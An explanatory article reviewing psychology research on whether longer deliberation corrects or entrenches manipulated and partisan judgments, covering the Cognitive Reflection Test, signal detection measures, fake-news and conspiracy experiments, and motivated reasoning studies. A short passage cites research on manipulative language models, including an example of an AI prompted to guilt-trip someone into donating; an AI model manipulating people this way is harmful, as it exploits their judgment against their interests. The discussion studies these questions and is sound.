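# Does thinking longer undo a manipulated judgment or entrench it? Lazy thinking versus motivated reasoning

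## What the dispute is about and how it is measured

Deliberation, or reflection, is slow, effortful thinking about a judgment, while intuition gives a quick answer. Psychologists who study belief in political falsehoods disagree about whether thinking longer leads people to correct a mistake or only makes them better at defending it.

A newspaper fact-checker is given a claim that burglaries in the city doubled in the year after the council cut the police budget. The accompanying bar chart shows a second bar twice as tall as the first. The fact-checker, who opposed the cut, marks the claim true. In fact burglaries rose only 5 per cent, from 400 to 420, but the rise looks like a doubling because the chart's vertical axis starts at 380. Her editor now gives her ten more minutes to check the claim, with no new information and no hint that anything is wrong.

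She may read the numbers on the axis and change her verdict. But she may also spend the ten minutes working out why burglaries would double with fewer police, remember a break-in on her own street, and end up more sure of the claim than before.

Asking whether the ten minutes "help" combines three questions. The first is whether deliberation makes her more accurate across all the claims she checks. The second is whether it widens the partisan gap, the difference between how she treats claims that suit her side and claims that do not. The third is whether it reverses a judgment that somebody has already manipulated, like the one about the burglaries.

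The three questions can have different answers. Suppose that nine of her ten errors this week are careless ones that anybody might make in a hurry. Extra time could correct all nine, and so greatly improve her accuracy, without changing the burglary verdict. She could also get better at telling true claims from false ones while becoming more lenient towards her own side. Evidence on accuracy therefore does not settle the other two questions, although writers on the subject often treat it as if it did. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested experimentally how deliberation affects belief in headlines, but they left to later work whether it helps people stop believing a false claim after it has been retracted.

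A manipulated judgment is one that a person reaches because something has bypassed or misdirected her assessment of the evidence. Definitions of manipulation often stress the bypassing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative language models, defines manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people judge, often covertly and often by avoiding deliberate scrutiny. More deliberation is the obvious remedy for manipulation that avoids scrutiny, such as an example in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) in which someone prompts an AI system to guilt-trip a person into giving to charity. But the same paper concludes that "bypassing rationality" is a poor criterion for manipulation, since it includes some influence that is not manipulative and misses some that is. The burglary chart is one case it misses, because the fact-checker still reasons,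 but from a bad starting point. It is much less obvious that more reasoning from there will help her.

The answer matters beyond psychology because some people propose using reflection to tell sound judgments from exploited ones. Under this test, called reflective endorsement, a judgment is sound if the person would still accept it after thinking it over, and exploited if she would reject it. The AI safety researchers Irving and Askell rely on a demanding version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They describe human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", and they imagine the answer a person would give with her biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time. They also doubt whether that answer is well defined for actual humans. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of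 how its AI model Claude should behave, contains a more everyday version: acceptable reliance on the model is the sort a person "would endorse on reflection". Real evaluators have limited time and knowledge. If the fact-checker notices the problem with the chart's axis when she reflects, she can reject the claim. If she instead thinks of a theory of policing that supports the claim, she endorses it, and the test counts a manipulated judgment as sound. The test therefore works only where reflection tends to expose the exploit, and whether it does is an empirical question.

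An evaluator's mistakes also affect the people who rely on the verdict, which is one reason AI researchers have taken up the question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that a model in training may be more capable than the humans who score it and may, for example, write code that they cannot assess just by reading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues add in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

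### Intuition, deliberation and the tests for them

Most of the research starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Intuition, or System 1, is quick and takes little effort, and it often relies on rough cues. Deliberation, or System 2, takes effort and concentration, and it can override an intuitive answer. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with two tasks. You recognise your maths teacher as soon as she walks into the room, however tired or unmotivated you are. To find the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator, you have to work through a procedure, because no answer comes to mind immediately.

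Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of three problems for which a wrong number springs to mind. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

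The other two items have the same structure. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, 100 machines need 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, not 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covered half the lake on day 47, not day 24.

The problems are easy to understand once explained, and the test is meant to measure whether a person stops to check their answer. Frederick found evidence that the wrong answer comes first. In the margins of the answer sheets, he saw 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92 per cent of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent. Of his 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, a third got none of the three problems right and 17 per cent got all three. Average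 scores ranged from 0.57 out of 3 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Researchers use the CRT score to measure how inclined a person is to think analytically, though they dispute how much of it simply reflects arithmetic skill. They use a separate test to measure numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. It also consists of word problems, but unlike those in the CRT, they need not contain a trap. A typical one asks what percentage of lottery tickets win a car if the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000. Researchers sometimes group CRT scores, numeracy, education and knowledge of science as "cognitive sophistication". These measures are not interchangeable, since a person can have a good degree and still answer 10 cents on the CRT, and a result for one measure may not hold for another.

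All such scores also have the limitation that they describe a person in general rather than how hard that person thought about a particular item. If high scorers judge news better, they may have thought harder about it, or they may equally know more about politics or read better newspapers. To find out what deliberation itself does, an experimenter has to vary how much people deliberate. One way is the two-response design, which Bago and colleagues used. Participants give a hurried first answer while holding something else in memory, then see the same item again and answer without time pressure. This allows a comparison between two answers from the same person about the same item.

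The usual test is the headline-rating task, in which participants judge a series of real social-media headlines, some true and some false. Bago and colleagues asked whether each headline "describes an event that actually happened in an accurate way", and participants answered yes or no. Each person saw sixteen headlines, eight that favored Republicans and eight that favored Democrats, with four true and four false in each group. The researchers also asked participants which party they supported, so they could sort each answer by whether the headline was true and whether it favored the participant's party.

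### Discernment, thresholds and sides

Scoring these answers by the number correct can mislead because, as Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) explain in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, plain accuracy mixes up how well someone distinguishes true headlines from false ones with how ready she is to believe headlines in general. For example, a participant who calls every headline false will get a perfect score on a count of falsehoods caught, even if she cannot tell true from false at all.

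Signal detection theory, which began in research on perception, separates the two. In this theory, a reader places every headline on a line that runs from "not at all convincing" on the left to "completely convincing" on the right. A plot of where the false headlines land forms a hump, mostly towards the left, and a plot of the true ones forms another, mostly towards the right. The humps overlap because some falsehoods are plausible and some true stories sound absurd.

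The distance between the two humps is her truth discernment. If they are far apart, she rarely confuses true headlines with false ones, and if they overlap completely, she is guessing. Her acceptance threshold is a vertical line that can sit anywhere across the picture. She calls everything to the right of it true and everything to the left false. True headlines are hits if they fall to the right of the line and misses if they fall to the left. False headlines are false alarms if they fall to the right and correct rejections if they fall to the left.

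Sliding the line to the right makes her stricter. She believes fewer falsehoods but also rejects more true stories, and the humps do not move. So rejecting more falsehoods does not, on its own, show that people have become better judges.

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the standard formulas for the two quantities. Let *H* be the share of true headlines the reader calls true, and *FA* the share of false headlines she calls true. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with one half at zero. Then

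discernment: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

threshold: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A larger *d′* means the humps lie further apart, and a larger *c* means a stricter reader. The simple version assumes both humps have the same width. Not everyone uses these formulas. Pennycook and Rand (2021) describe a rougher equivalent of the threshold, which they call overall belief and define as the average or sum of a person's belief in true and in false news.

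A partisan may have a higher threshold for judging a headline true when it does not suit her side than when it does. She then more readily accepts friendly headlines and rejects unfriendly ones, whether or not they are true. The distance between her two thresholds is the partisan gap, which Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, call myside bias. A reader can have a wide gap and still discern equally well on both sides, so measuring only discernment will miss it. Batailler and colleagues use the term motivated reflection for a gap that is wider among people who score higher on analytic thinking.

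This picture covers two of the three questions. Deliberation raises accuracy, in the sense that matters, if it moves the humps apart, and it widens the partisan gap if it moves the two lines apart. The picture doesn't cover the question about reversal, because both measures are averages over many headlines and don't track what happens to a particular belief after someone has manipulated it. To study reversal, a researcher has to mislead people first, record what they think, and then measure how further thought affects it.

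### Four accounts of what deliberation does

According to the lazy-thinking account, which Bago and colleagues call the classical account, people believe falsehoods because they fail to deliberate, so those given more time to think should tend to correct themselves. On the motivated-reasoning account, people reason toward conclusions they want to reach, often to keep their standing in a group they value, and better reasoners do this more effectively. On the prior-belief account, people weigh a new claim against how probable they already thought it was, so two sides that start from different beliefs reach different verdicts even if neither wants a particular conclusion. On the account that treats reasoning as justification, people have usually made the judgment by intuition before they start deliberating, and deliberation mostly adds reasons for it.

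Bago and colleagues spell out the opposite predictions that the lazy-thinking and motivated-reasoning accounts make about headlines. If lazy thinking is the problem, extra time to think should lower belief in false headlines and leave belief in true ones unchanged, whichever party they favor. If motivated reasoning is the problem, extra time should raise belief in headlines that favor the reader's party and lower belief in those that don't, whether or not they are true. The role of prior beliefs is harder to test because, as Batailler and colleagues note, a person who treats consistency with what she already believes as a sign of truth will also accept stories that favor her side and dismiss those that don't. A partisan gap in belief is therefore not enough to show that anyone is protecting an identity.

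## The view that people are misled because they think too little

According to the lazy-thinking account, people avoid the effort of deliberating when they can. A claim that is familiar, exciting or confidently stated tends to feel right, and people usually go by that feeling without checking whether it is reliable. The fact-checker with the burglary chart saw that one bar was twice as tall as the other and did not check further.

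Gordon Pennycook and David Rand are the best-known defenders of this view. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they put it in its strongest form, arguing that believers in fake news have simply not thought about it enough, and that their reasoning is not serving to protect an identity.

Some of Pennycook's evidence for this doesn't involve politics. In *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (2025), an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he describes giving people sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which a website had assembled at random from a New Age author's buzzwords. People who relied more on gut feeling found such sentences more profound. Party loyalty can hardly explain this, since the sentence favors no party. A simpler explanation is that they hadn't asked what it meant. He also points out that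 people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others, sometimes even ones that contradict it. Someone defending a cherished position ought to notice the contradiction, although a general distrust of officials could also produce this pattern.

### Cognitive reflection and belief in false headlines

High CRT scorers should be the most likely to believe false stories that suit their politics if the motivated-reasoning account is right, and the least likely if the lazy-thinking account is right. Pennycook and Rand tested these predictions with fake news, meaning fabricated stories that imitate real reports. In January 2017, they had 802 Americans rate 30 headlines presented as Facebook posts. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Half the headlines were true and came from mainstream outlets, and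 half were fabrications taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. Ten favored Democrats, ten favored Republicans and ten were apolitical. One false story favoring Democrats was about a federal court in Pennsylvania granting the authority to remove Trump, and one favoring Republicans was about Hillary Clinton being drunk on election night.

Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale and then took a seven-item version of the CRT. A second study that summer, with 2,644 people and 24 political headlines, brought the total to 3,446 participants.

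High scorers believed the false headlines less, including those that favored their own side. Among people who preferred Clinton to Trump, the correlation between CRT score and belief in false pro-Democratic headlines was −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) Among Trump supporters judging false pro-Republican headlines, it was −0.08 in the first study, which is too small to tell from chance, and −0.14 in the second. High scorers believed the true headlines about as much as low scorers did, or slightly more, so they were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

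The correlation between CRT score and discernment was modest, never rising above 0.28, so the test accounted for at most 8 per cent of the variation in discernment between people. The correlation remained when Pennycook and Rand removed the headlines that participants had already seen, which means that high scorers were not just recognising particular stories. But background knowledge could still explain part of it, because a person who knows what federal courts can do will find the Pennsylvania story odd without stopping to reflect. Pennycook and Rand also leave open whether the disposition to think or the ability to think matters more.

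Pennycook and Rand (2019) report a second result that seems to count against motivated reasoning. In both studies, participants were better at telling true from false among headlines that suited their own side ("friendly" headlines). Pennycook and Rand concluded that they had found no evidence of motivated reasoning. That goes too far, because people can be better at telling true from false among friendly headlines and still hold them to a lower threshold. Participants did rate friendly falsehoods as more accurate than unfriendly ones. *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand's 2021 review of the field, reports both better discernment for friendly news and more belief in it overall. The 2019 paper suggests that the extra belief comes from the different views each side already has about what is plausible. Other researchers have since developed that suggestion into a rival account.

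### What high scorers seem to check

To find out what high scorers were responding to, Pennycook and Rand calculated the correlation between CRT score and belief for each of the 44 political headlines. They did this separately for Clinton supporters and Trump supporters, which gave 88 correlations. Another group had already rated how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 to 7, and how far it favored one party.

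The plausibility ratings closely predicted the 88 correlations, with a correlation of 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters. High scorers were harsher than low scorers on headlines that sounded far-fetched and more generous to those that sounded likely. How strongly a headline favored a party barely predicted the correlations.

This fits the idea that reflective people check what they read, and it suggests that they do so by asking whether the story is likely. That works well on fake news, because people who invent stories to go viral tend to invent implausible ones. Pennycook and Rand say in a footnote that they think high scorers use plausibility where it is correlated with truth, as it was in this set of headlines, rather than relying on it in general.

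Someone who wants to mislead a careful reader will choose a plausible falsehood. A rise in burglaries after a cut to the police seems plausible, especially to someone who opposed the cut. Asking whether the claim is likely would not lead the fact-checker to look at the chart's axis, and it might make her more confident in the claim. So the finding supports the lazy-thinking account for implausible falsehoods but gives little reason to extend it to plausible ones.

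Pennycook and Rand similarly limit their own account when they discuss climate change, where other researchers had found that more analytic people disagree more along party lines. They suggest that laypeople do not know what climate scientists know, so there is no particular reason to expect thinking hard to lead them to the right answer.

### Slanted headlines and other countries

Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, accepted that invented stories are a limited test of motivated reasoning, because a blatant fabrication leaves a motivated reasoner very little room to argue. The researchers therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report a real event in a slanted way. In one headline, Trump "Says Stupid Things On Fox" and prosecutors use his words against him within two hours. Trump had made an admission about his former lawyer, but the headline left out what he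 had admitted.

Of the 1,973 participants, 996 came from MTurk and 977 from Lucid, a survey supplier that matches its samples to the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. About half judged whether each of 30 headlines was accurate and unbiased, and the rest said whether they would share it.

The table shows the correlation between CRT score and belief in misleading headlines that favor the reader's own side. If skilled thinkers engage in motivated reasoning, these correlations should be positive. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

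| Sample | Kind of headline | Democrats, pro-Democratic headlines | Republicans, pro-Republican headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand, first study | False | −0.25 | −0.08* |
| Pennycook and Rand, second study | False | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Ross and colleagues, MTurk | False | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| Ross and colleagues, Lucid | False | −0.21 | −0.11* |
| Ross and colleagues, MTurk | Hyperpartisan | −0.04* | −0.21 |
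| Ross and colleagues, Lucid | Hyperpartisan | −0.10* | −0.20 |

(Both papers sorted people by whether they preferred Clinton or Trump.)

None of the numbers is positive, which is strong evidence against the idea that analytic people are especially likely to believe falsehoods that favor their own side. It is weaker evidence that analytic thinking protects people from those falsehoods, because reflective Democrats did no better than unreflective ones on headlines that favored their party.

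The results for true headlines fit the account less well. Among Republicans on MTurk, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to believe true stories that favored Republicans (0.22) and less likely to believe true stories that favored Democrats (−0.21), as one would expect if they were reasoning to defend their side. The Lucid sample showed the same pattern, but so weakly that it could be chance. Ross and colleagues concede that the results are consistent with motivated reasoning among Republicans. They also mention other explanations, including their choice of headlines and the two parties' differing prior beliefs, and note that they did not design the study to look for a difference between parties. They conclude that "on balance, reasoning helps more than it hurts" when people judge headlines, which is a much weaker claim than that people are misled because they fail to think.

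Most of the relationships were weaker in the Lucid sample than among MTurk workers, which gives some support to the common objection that MTurk workers are unlike the public. However, the Lucid participants also did much worse on the CRT, and their scores varied less, which by itself weakens correlations. It is therefore unclear whether reflection helps ordinary Americans less or the test measured them less well.

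The link between reflection and accuracy also holds outside the United States. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, showed 34,286 social media users ten true and ten false headlines each about COVID-19. About a quarter of the users rated the headlines for accuracy, and in every country those with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The average effect was small (b = 0.034 for each standard deviation of CRT score). People who placed more importance on accuracy when sharing were also better at this, with a somewhat larger effect (b = 0.049), so wanting to be right seems to matter at least as much as being reflective. The study used the same pool of headlines in every country and did not sort them by political side, so its breadth strengthens the case on accuracy but provides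 no evidence about the partisan gap.

A much smaller study, *Evaluation of misinformation among pro-Ukrainian Latvians* (Priedols and Dimdins, 2023), did separate falsehoods by side. It showed 115 supporters of Ukraine pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian misinformation in the style of ordinary Facebook posts. Participants judged the pro-Ukrainian falsehoods more accurate. Those with high CRT scores were more sceptical of the pro-Ukrainian falsehoods than low scorers were, but the two groups did not differ on the pro-Russian ones. The gap in perceived accuracy between the two sides' falsehoods was therefore narrower among more reflective people, though with so few participants this is only a hint.

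### The same headline, fast and then slow

None of these studies varied how much people deliberated, but Bago and colleagues did, using the two-response design. They ran a pre-test with 623 people on politically neutral headlines and a main experiment with 1,012 people on political ones.

For each headline, participants in the two-response group first memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. Holding the pattern in mind uses up the working memory that deliberation needs. They then had seven seconds to read the headline and say whether it was accurate, after which they answered again with no time limit. Other participants answered once per headline, also with no time limit.

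In the pre-test, where nobody had a political reason to prefer one answer, deliberation improved discernment (b = 0.47). The main test used political headlines, and there too people believed false headlines less in their second answers, while their belief in true ones stayed about the same. The interaction between headline truth and answer (first or second) was b = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52).

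That number is on a logarithmic scale of odds, so the odds of calling a true headline accurate, divided by the odds of calling a false one accurate, grew by a factor of about 1.4 (*e* to the power 0.36). In an invented example, a reader in a hurry accepts 60 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones. If she still accepts 60 per cent of the true ones after deliberating, an improvement of this size lowers her acceptance of false ones to about 23 per cent. Deliberation helps her noticeably, but she still believes most of the false headlines she accepted in a hurry.

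People rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate than those that did not, and this gap was about the same in their hurried and unhurried answers. The interaction between the answer (hurried or unhurried) and whether the headline suited the participant's politics was b = 0.004, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17. The interval rules out a large widening of the gap, though a change of up to about a fifth in the odds would fit the data. Just as importantly, the gap did not shrink with further thought. Whatever led people to favor their own side was already affecting their answers in the first seven seconds.

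People who answered only once also told true headlines from false ones better than the two-response group did in its hurried answers (b = 0.34). This suggests that the improvement did not come only from being asked twice, which might hint that the first answer was wrong. In this comparison, hurried people were less willing to accept true headlines that favored the *other* party, but hurry made no difference to true headlines that favored their own. Time to think therefore made people fairer to the other side's true stories, the opposite of what motivated reasoning should produce. However, Bago and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, and the evidence that the effect differed between headlines favoring each side was not strong (p = 0.035).

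The hurried answers may also partly reflect reading speed. The researchers set the limit at seven seconds, the average time a separate group took to read a headline. Slower readers may have answered before they had taken it in, and some of the later improvement could then come from finishing the headline. Reflective people evidently have some advantage before they reflect, since high CRT scorers were already better at telling true headlines from false ones in their hurried answers, although the gap grew with time to think.

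### When a first answer sticks

Bago and colleagues found that a hurried first answer can anchor a later one, even when people have unlimited time to reconsider. They compared these second answers with those of people who answered only once, after thinking. With headlines that favored the other party, people who had first given a hurried answer ended up believing more of the false ones and fewer of the true ones. If hurried mistakes were only failures to check, the extra time should have removed this difference. The pre-test showed a similar effect for neutral headlines. Headlines that favored people's own party showed no such effect, and the researchers did not know why.

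This part of the experiment comes closest to the question of reversal. The fact-checker has already marked the burglary claim true when her editor gives her ten more minutes, so she is more like someone who has already given a hurried answer than someone who starts fresh. The anchoring was small, and for political headlines the evidence is again only moderate (p = 0.037). But nobody had misled these participants or given them a reason to defend their first answer, which they had given just by pressing a button a few seconds earlier.

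### Whether headlines are a fair test

In reply to the complaint about MTurk, Bago and colleagues say they did not need a politically representative sample because they were comparing friendly with unfriendly headlines, not Democrats with Republicans. This is a reasonable answer to a worry about the balance of the parties, but it does not address the possibility that MTurk workers, who answer questions for money, are more willing than other people to think again when asked.

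The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who did much to develop the motivated-reasoning account, raised a different objection. He pointed out that participants believed few of the false headlines, so experiments like these may miss the people who do fall for such stories, and those people may reason differently. Bago and colleagues concede that this is possible and call it a problem for all survey research on misinformation. They suggest using social media advertisements to recruit people who have shared false stories.

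Headlines are also short and make a claim without arguing for it, so a reader who deliberates has only her own knowledge to work with. But misleading material often includes reasons for its claims, and a reader who thinks longer about it also spends longer on those reasons.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2022), in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, applied their method to this kind of material and got much less encouraging results. Participants read explanations of events that came in three versions. In the official version of Princess Diana's death, a drunk driver crashed at twice the speed limit. In the conspiratorial version, the British secret service killed her on behalf of the royal family. A third version, which the researchers called a refutation, only raised doubts about the official story, with questions such as why she took 26 minutes to reach hospital and why, if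 she always wore a seat belt, she had not worn one that night.

In the first study, 1,028 people rated explanations of nine famous events, including the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination. Those who had time to deliberate were no better at telling official explanations from conspiratorial ones than those who answered under time pressure while remembering dots (b = 0.06, p = 0.31). In the second study, 1,000 people considered less familiar theories, such as the idea that environmental terrorists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. This time, deliberation did help people tell the two kinds of explanation apart (b = 0.16, p = 0.003).

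The researchers also tightened the time limit in the second study, so the results don't establish that deliberation works on new theories and fails once people have made up their minds. People in the first study had between 31 and 62 seconds for their hurried answer, which may have been long enough to deliberate, whereas people in the second had only about 15 seconds for the explanation itself. The results were also fragile. When the researchers compared each person's first and second answers, instead of comparing different people, the benefit appeared in the first study and not in the second.

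The benefit in the second study was also uneven. Bago and colleagues had asked participants beforehand how strongly they believed that small groups secretly manipulate world events. Deliberation helped the quarter least inclined to believe this and the quarter most inclined to, but not the half in between. Under the simple lazy-thinking account, every group should have improved, and if people just deliberate their way back to what they already believe, the most conspiratorial should have got worse. The researchers suggest that people in the middle may not care much either way. They also warn that their "extreme" believers, who were willing to fill in an academic survey, may not have been very extreme.

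The results for refutations are more relevant to manipulation. Deliberation did not improve people's overall ability to tell refutations from official explanations in either study. A text that raises doubts gives a thoughtful reader plenty to think about, but extra time is of little use if she lacks the outside information to judge whether 26 minutes was unusual.

The first conspiracy study also casts doubt on the CRT evidence. High scorers were considerably better than low scorers at separating official from conspiratorial explanations (b = 0.38), even though time to deliberate made no detectable difference. Their advantage must therefore have come largely from something other than extra thought about the explanation in front of them, perhaps knowledge or a long-standing habit of distrusting such theories. If the same is true of headlines, the correlations from 16 countries show who judges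 well but are much weaker evidence of what thinking longer would do for others.

### How its supporters put the view now

Pennycook still holds the view but allows for more exceptions. In the interview with Carroll, he calls the problem "lazy thinking" or unmotivated reasoning, and says people believe many false and badly supported things because they haven't thought about them. He acknowledges that some people do have motives, such as trolls and people with something to sell. He says everybody has blind spots, and that his own is the Toronto Maple Leafs, an ice hockey team he prefers not to be rational about. He also accepts that people can overthink.

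In their 2021 review, Pennycook and Rand had already attributed poor discernment to a lack of relevant knowledge as well as a lack of careful reasoning. Other researchers now also tend to qualify the view. In *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, Ilis, Ilis and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence as showing that errors "often" reflect too little analytic thinking rather than "purely" motivated bias.

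The evidence is mixed even for the trait at the centre of this view, need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Dolan (2025), in *New study links cognitive style to health misinformation detection*, reports on research in which it was the strongest predictor of spotting false health posts. But Ilis and colleagues point to other studies in which it predicted little once researchers controlled for general cognitive ability.

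Pennycook has also come to put more weight on overconfidence, which he calls "the mother of all biases". He and his colleagues show people images so blurred that they can only guess what is in them, and then ask how many they got right. People who are sure they did well are also more likely to believe conspiracy theories. On this account, a person may fail to check a judgment because checking is tiring or because nothing has made her suspect a mistake. More time helps with the first problem more than the second, and a competent manipulator will take care not to arouse suspicion.

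Pennycook says we don't yet know whether people can learn to reflect more, because psychologists usually have their participants for only 15 to 30 minutes and nobody has run the long, intensive experiments that would settle the question. He is more confident that expertise makes people more reflective within their subject. People who have studied a subject in depth have learned how complicated it is, so they are quicker to stop and question a simple claim about it, but they can be quite unreflective about everything else. If he is right, how the fact-checker uses her ten minutes will depend partly on whether she has been misled by a chart's axis before.

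## The view that better reasoners defend their side better

According to the motivated-reasoning account, people work harder on evidence they want to reject than on evidence they want to accept. The fact-checker knows how charts mislead, but she may never apply that knowledge to this chart because it supports the verdict she has already given. If she does apply it, she may use it to find better reasons for that verdict.

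### Finding reasons for a wanted conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal people have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think are best suited to finding it. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods they think are most likely to produce it.

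People can't simply believe whatever they like, though. Kunda argued that they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They build this case by searching their memories selectively. A student who wants to think she will do well academically may remember more of her past successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she also knows things that would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. If it is mainly the need for a respectable case that stops people from believing what they want, then people who are good at making cases can more easily reach the conclusions they want.

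Wanting to be accurate helped in many of the studies that Kunda reviewed. In one, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on ethnic stereotypes when they marked essays. In another, a simulated murder trial, they gave less undue weight to the evidence they heard first. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expecting to justify a judgment reduced bias only if people expected it before they saw the evidence. If they learned of it after seeing the evidence but before giving their judgment, it made no difference. That is discouraging for the fact-checker, whose editor asks her to think again after she has read the chart, although she can still look at it.

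### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known evidence that people judge evidence by its conclusion comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). "Biased assimilation" is their name for accepting welcome evidence uncritically while looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence. They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

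For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result and reported how much it had changed their view, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies. They rated its quality, wrote an essay explaining their rating, and reported again how much their view had changed.

Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done. The table shows the average change in attitude that the students reported, as reproduced in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020). Positive numbers mean a move towards supporting the death penalty.

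| Study | Supporters, result only | Opponents, result only | Supporters, after details and essay | Opponents, after details and essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Death penalty does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the result, both groups moved towards the evidence. After working through the details, both groups said that each study, whichever side it supported, had moved them further towards the side they started on.

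There are several reasons to be cautious about reading this as deliberation entrenching a view. The students had more material as well as more time, so they may have moved because the criticisms included objections they would not have thought of. They also reported their own change of mind, which people may not do accurately. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online, each side again reported moving further towards its own position. But people had hardly moved towards the other side after seeing the result alone, so the difference between a brief look and a long one was much smaller.

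Guess and Coppock mainly object that the original 1979 study had no control group. Everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so the study couldn't show what effect a different mixture would have had. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. They also point out that no replication that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed, had found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had earlier concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

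The finding that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly has held up much better than the finding that such evidence strengthens their original view. A person can think a study is poor and still be a little less sure of her view after reading it.

### Why political knowledge may make it worse

Discounting an argument takes some effort. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Someone who knows more about a subject can draw on more knowledge to refute such arguments.

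Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested this idea in two experiments, with 126 and 136 political science students. The topics were gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, each labelled with the organisation that had made it. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side. The researchers repeatedly asked them to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have encouraged accuracy.

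The students still tended to choose arguments from their own side, rate them as stronger, and argue against opposing ones. Their attitudes also became more extreme, which Taber and Lodge measured directly with a set of six questions before and after each task. This change was greatest among students who felt most strongly and among those who did best on a 17-question politics quiz, which asked, for example, what proportion of Congress is needed to override a presidential veto.

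Taber and Lodge had predicted this. In their terms, strong feelings give people the motive for bias, and political knowledge gives them the opportunity. However, the quiz measures what people know about politics, not whether they stop to check their answers. The experiments are evidence that knowledge can help people defend a position, but they do not show what a more reflective person with the same knowledge would have done.

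### The cost of being wrong and the cost of dissent

Taber and Lodge trace the bias to the feelings that political subjects arouse before people have had time to think, while Dan Kahan traces it to people's interests. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argues that an ordinary citizen doesn't suffer for being wrong about climate change, because how she votes, what she buys and what she says about it have too little influence to affect the climate or government policy. But if the people around her treat a belief about the climate as a sign of loyalty, she could lose their trust, her standing in the community and even her chances of work by disagreeing with them.

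It therefore makes sense for her to read the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with them. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition. People of modest ability can do it, because learning what one's friends believe takes little skill. More able people have just as much reason to agree with their group, and they can find support for its position in evidence that most of its members couldn't follow. Kahan therefore expects the best reasoners to be the most divided.

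He does not consider this irrational. If a person needs her beliefs to show whose side she is on, then reasoning that reliably produces such beliefs serves her well, and he calls it "expressively rational". But if all of a country's citizens reason this way, they will be slow to agree on facts that matter to all of them, and no one citizen can improve the situation by changing her mind. Kahan and colleagues therefore doubt that better science teaching would end such disputes. They think the remedy is to stop factual questions from becoming signs of group membership.

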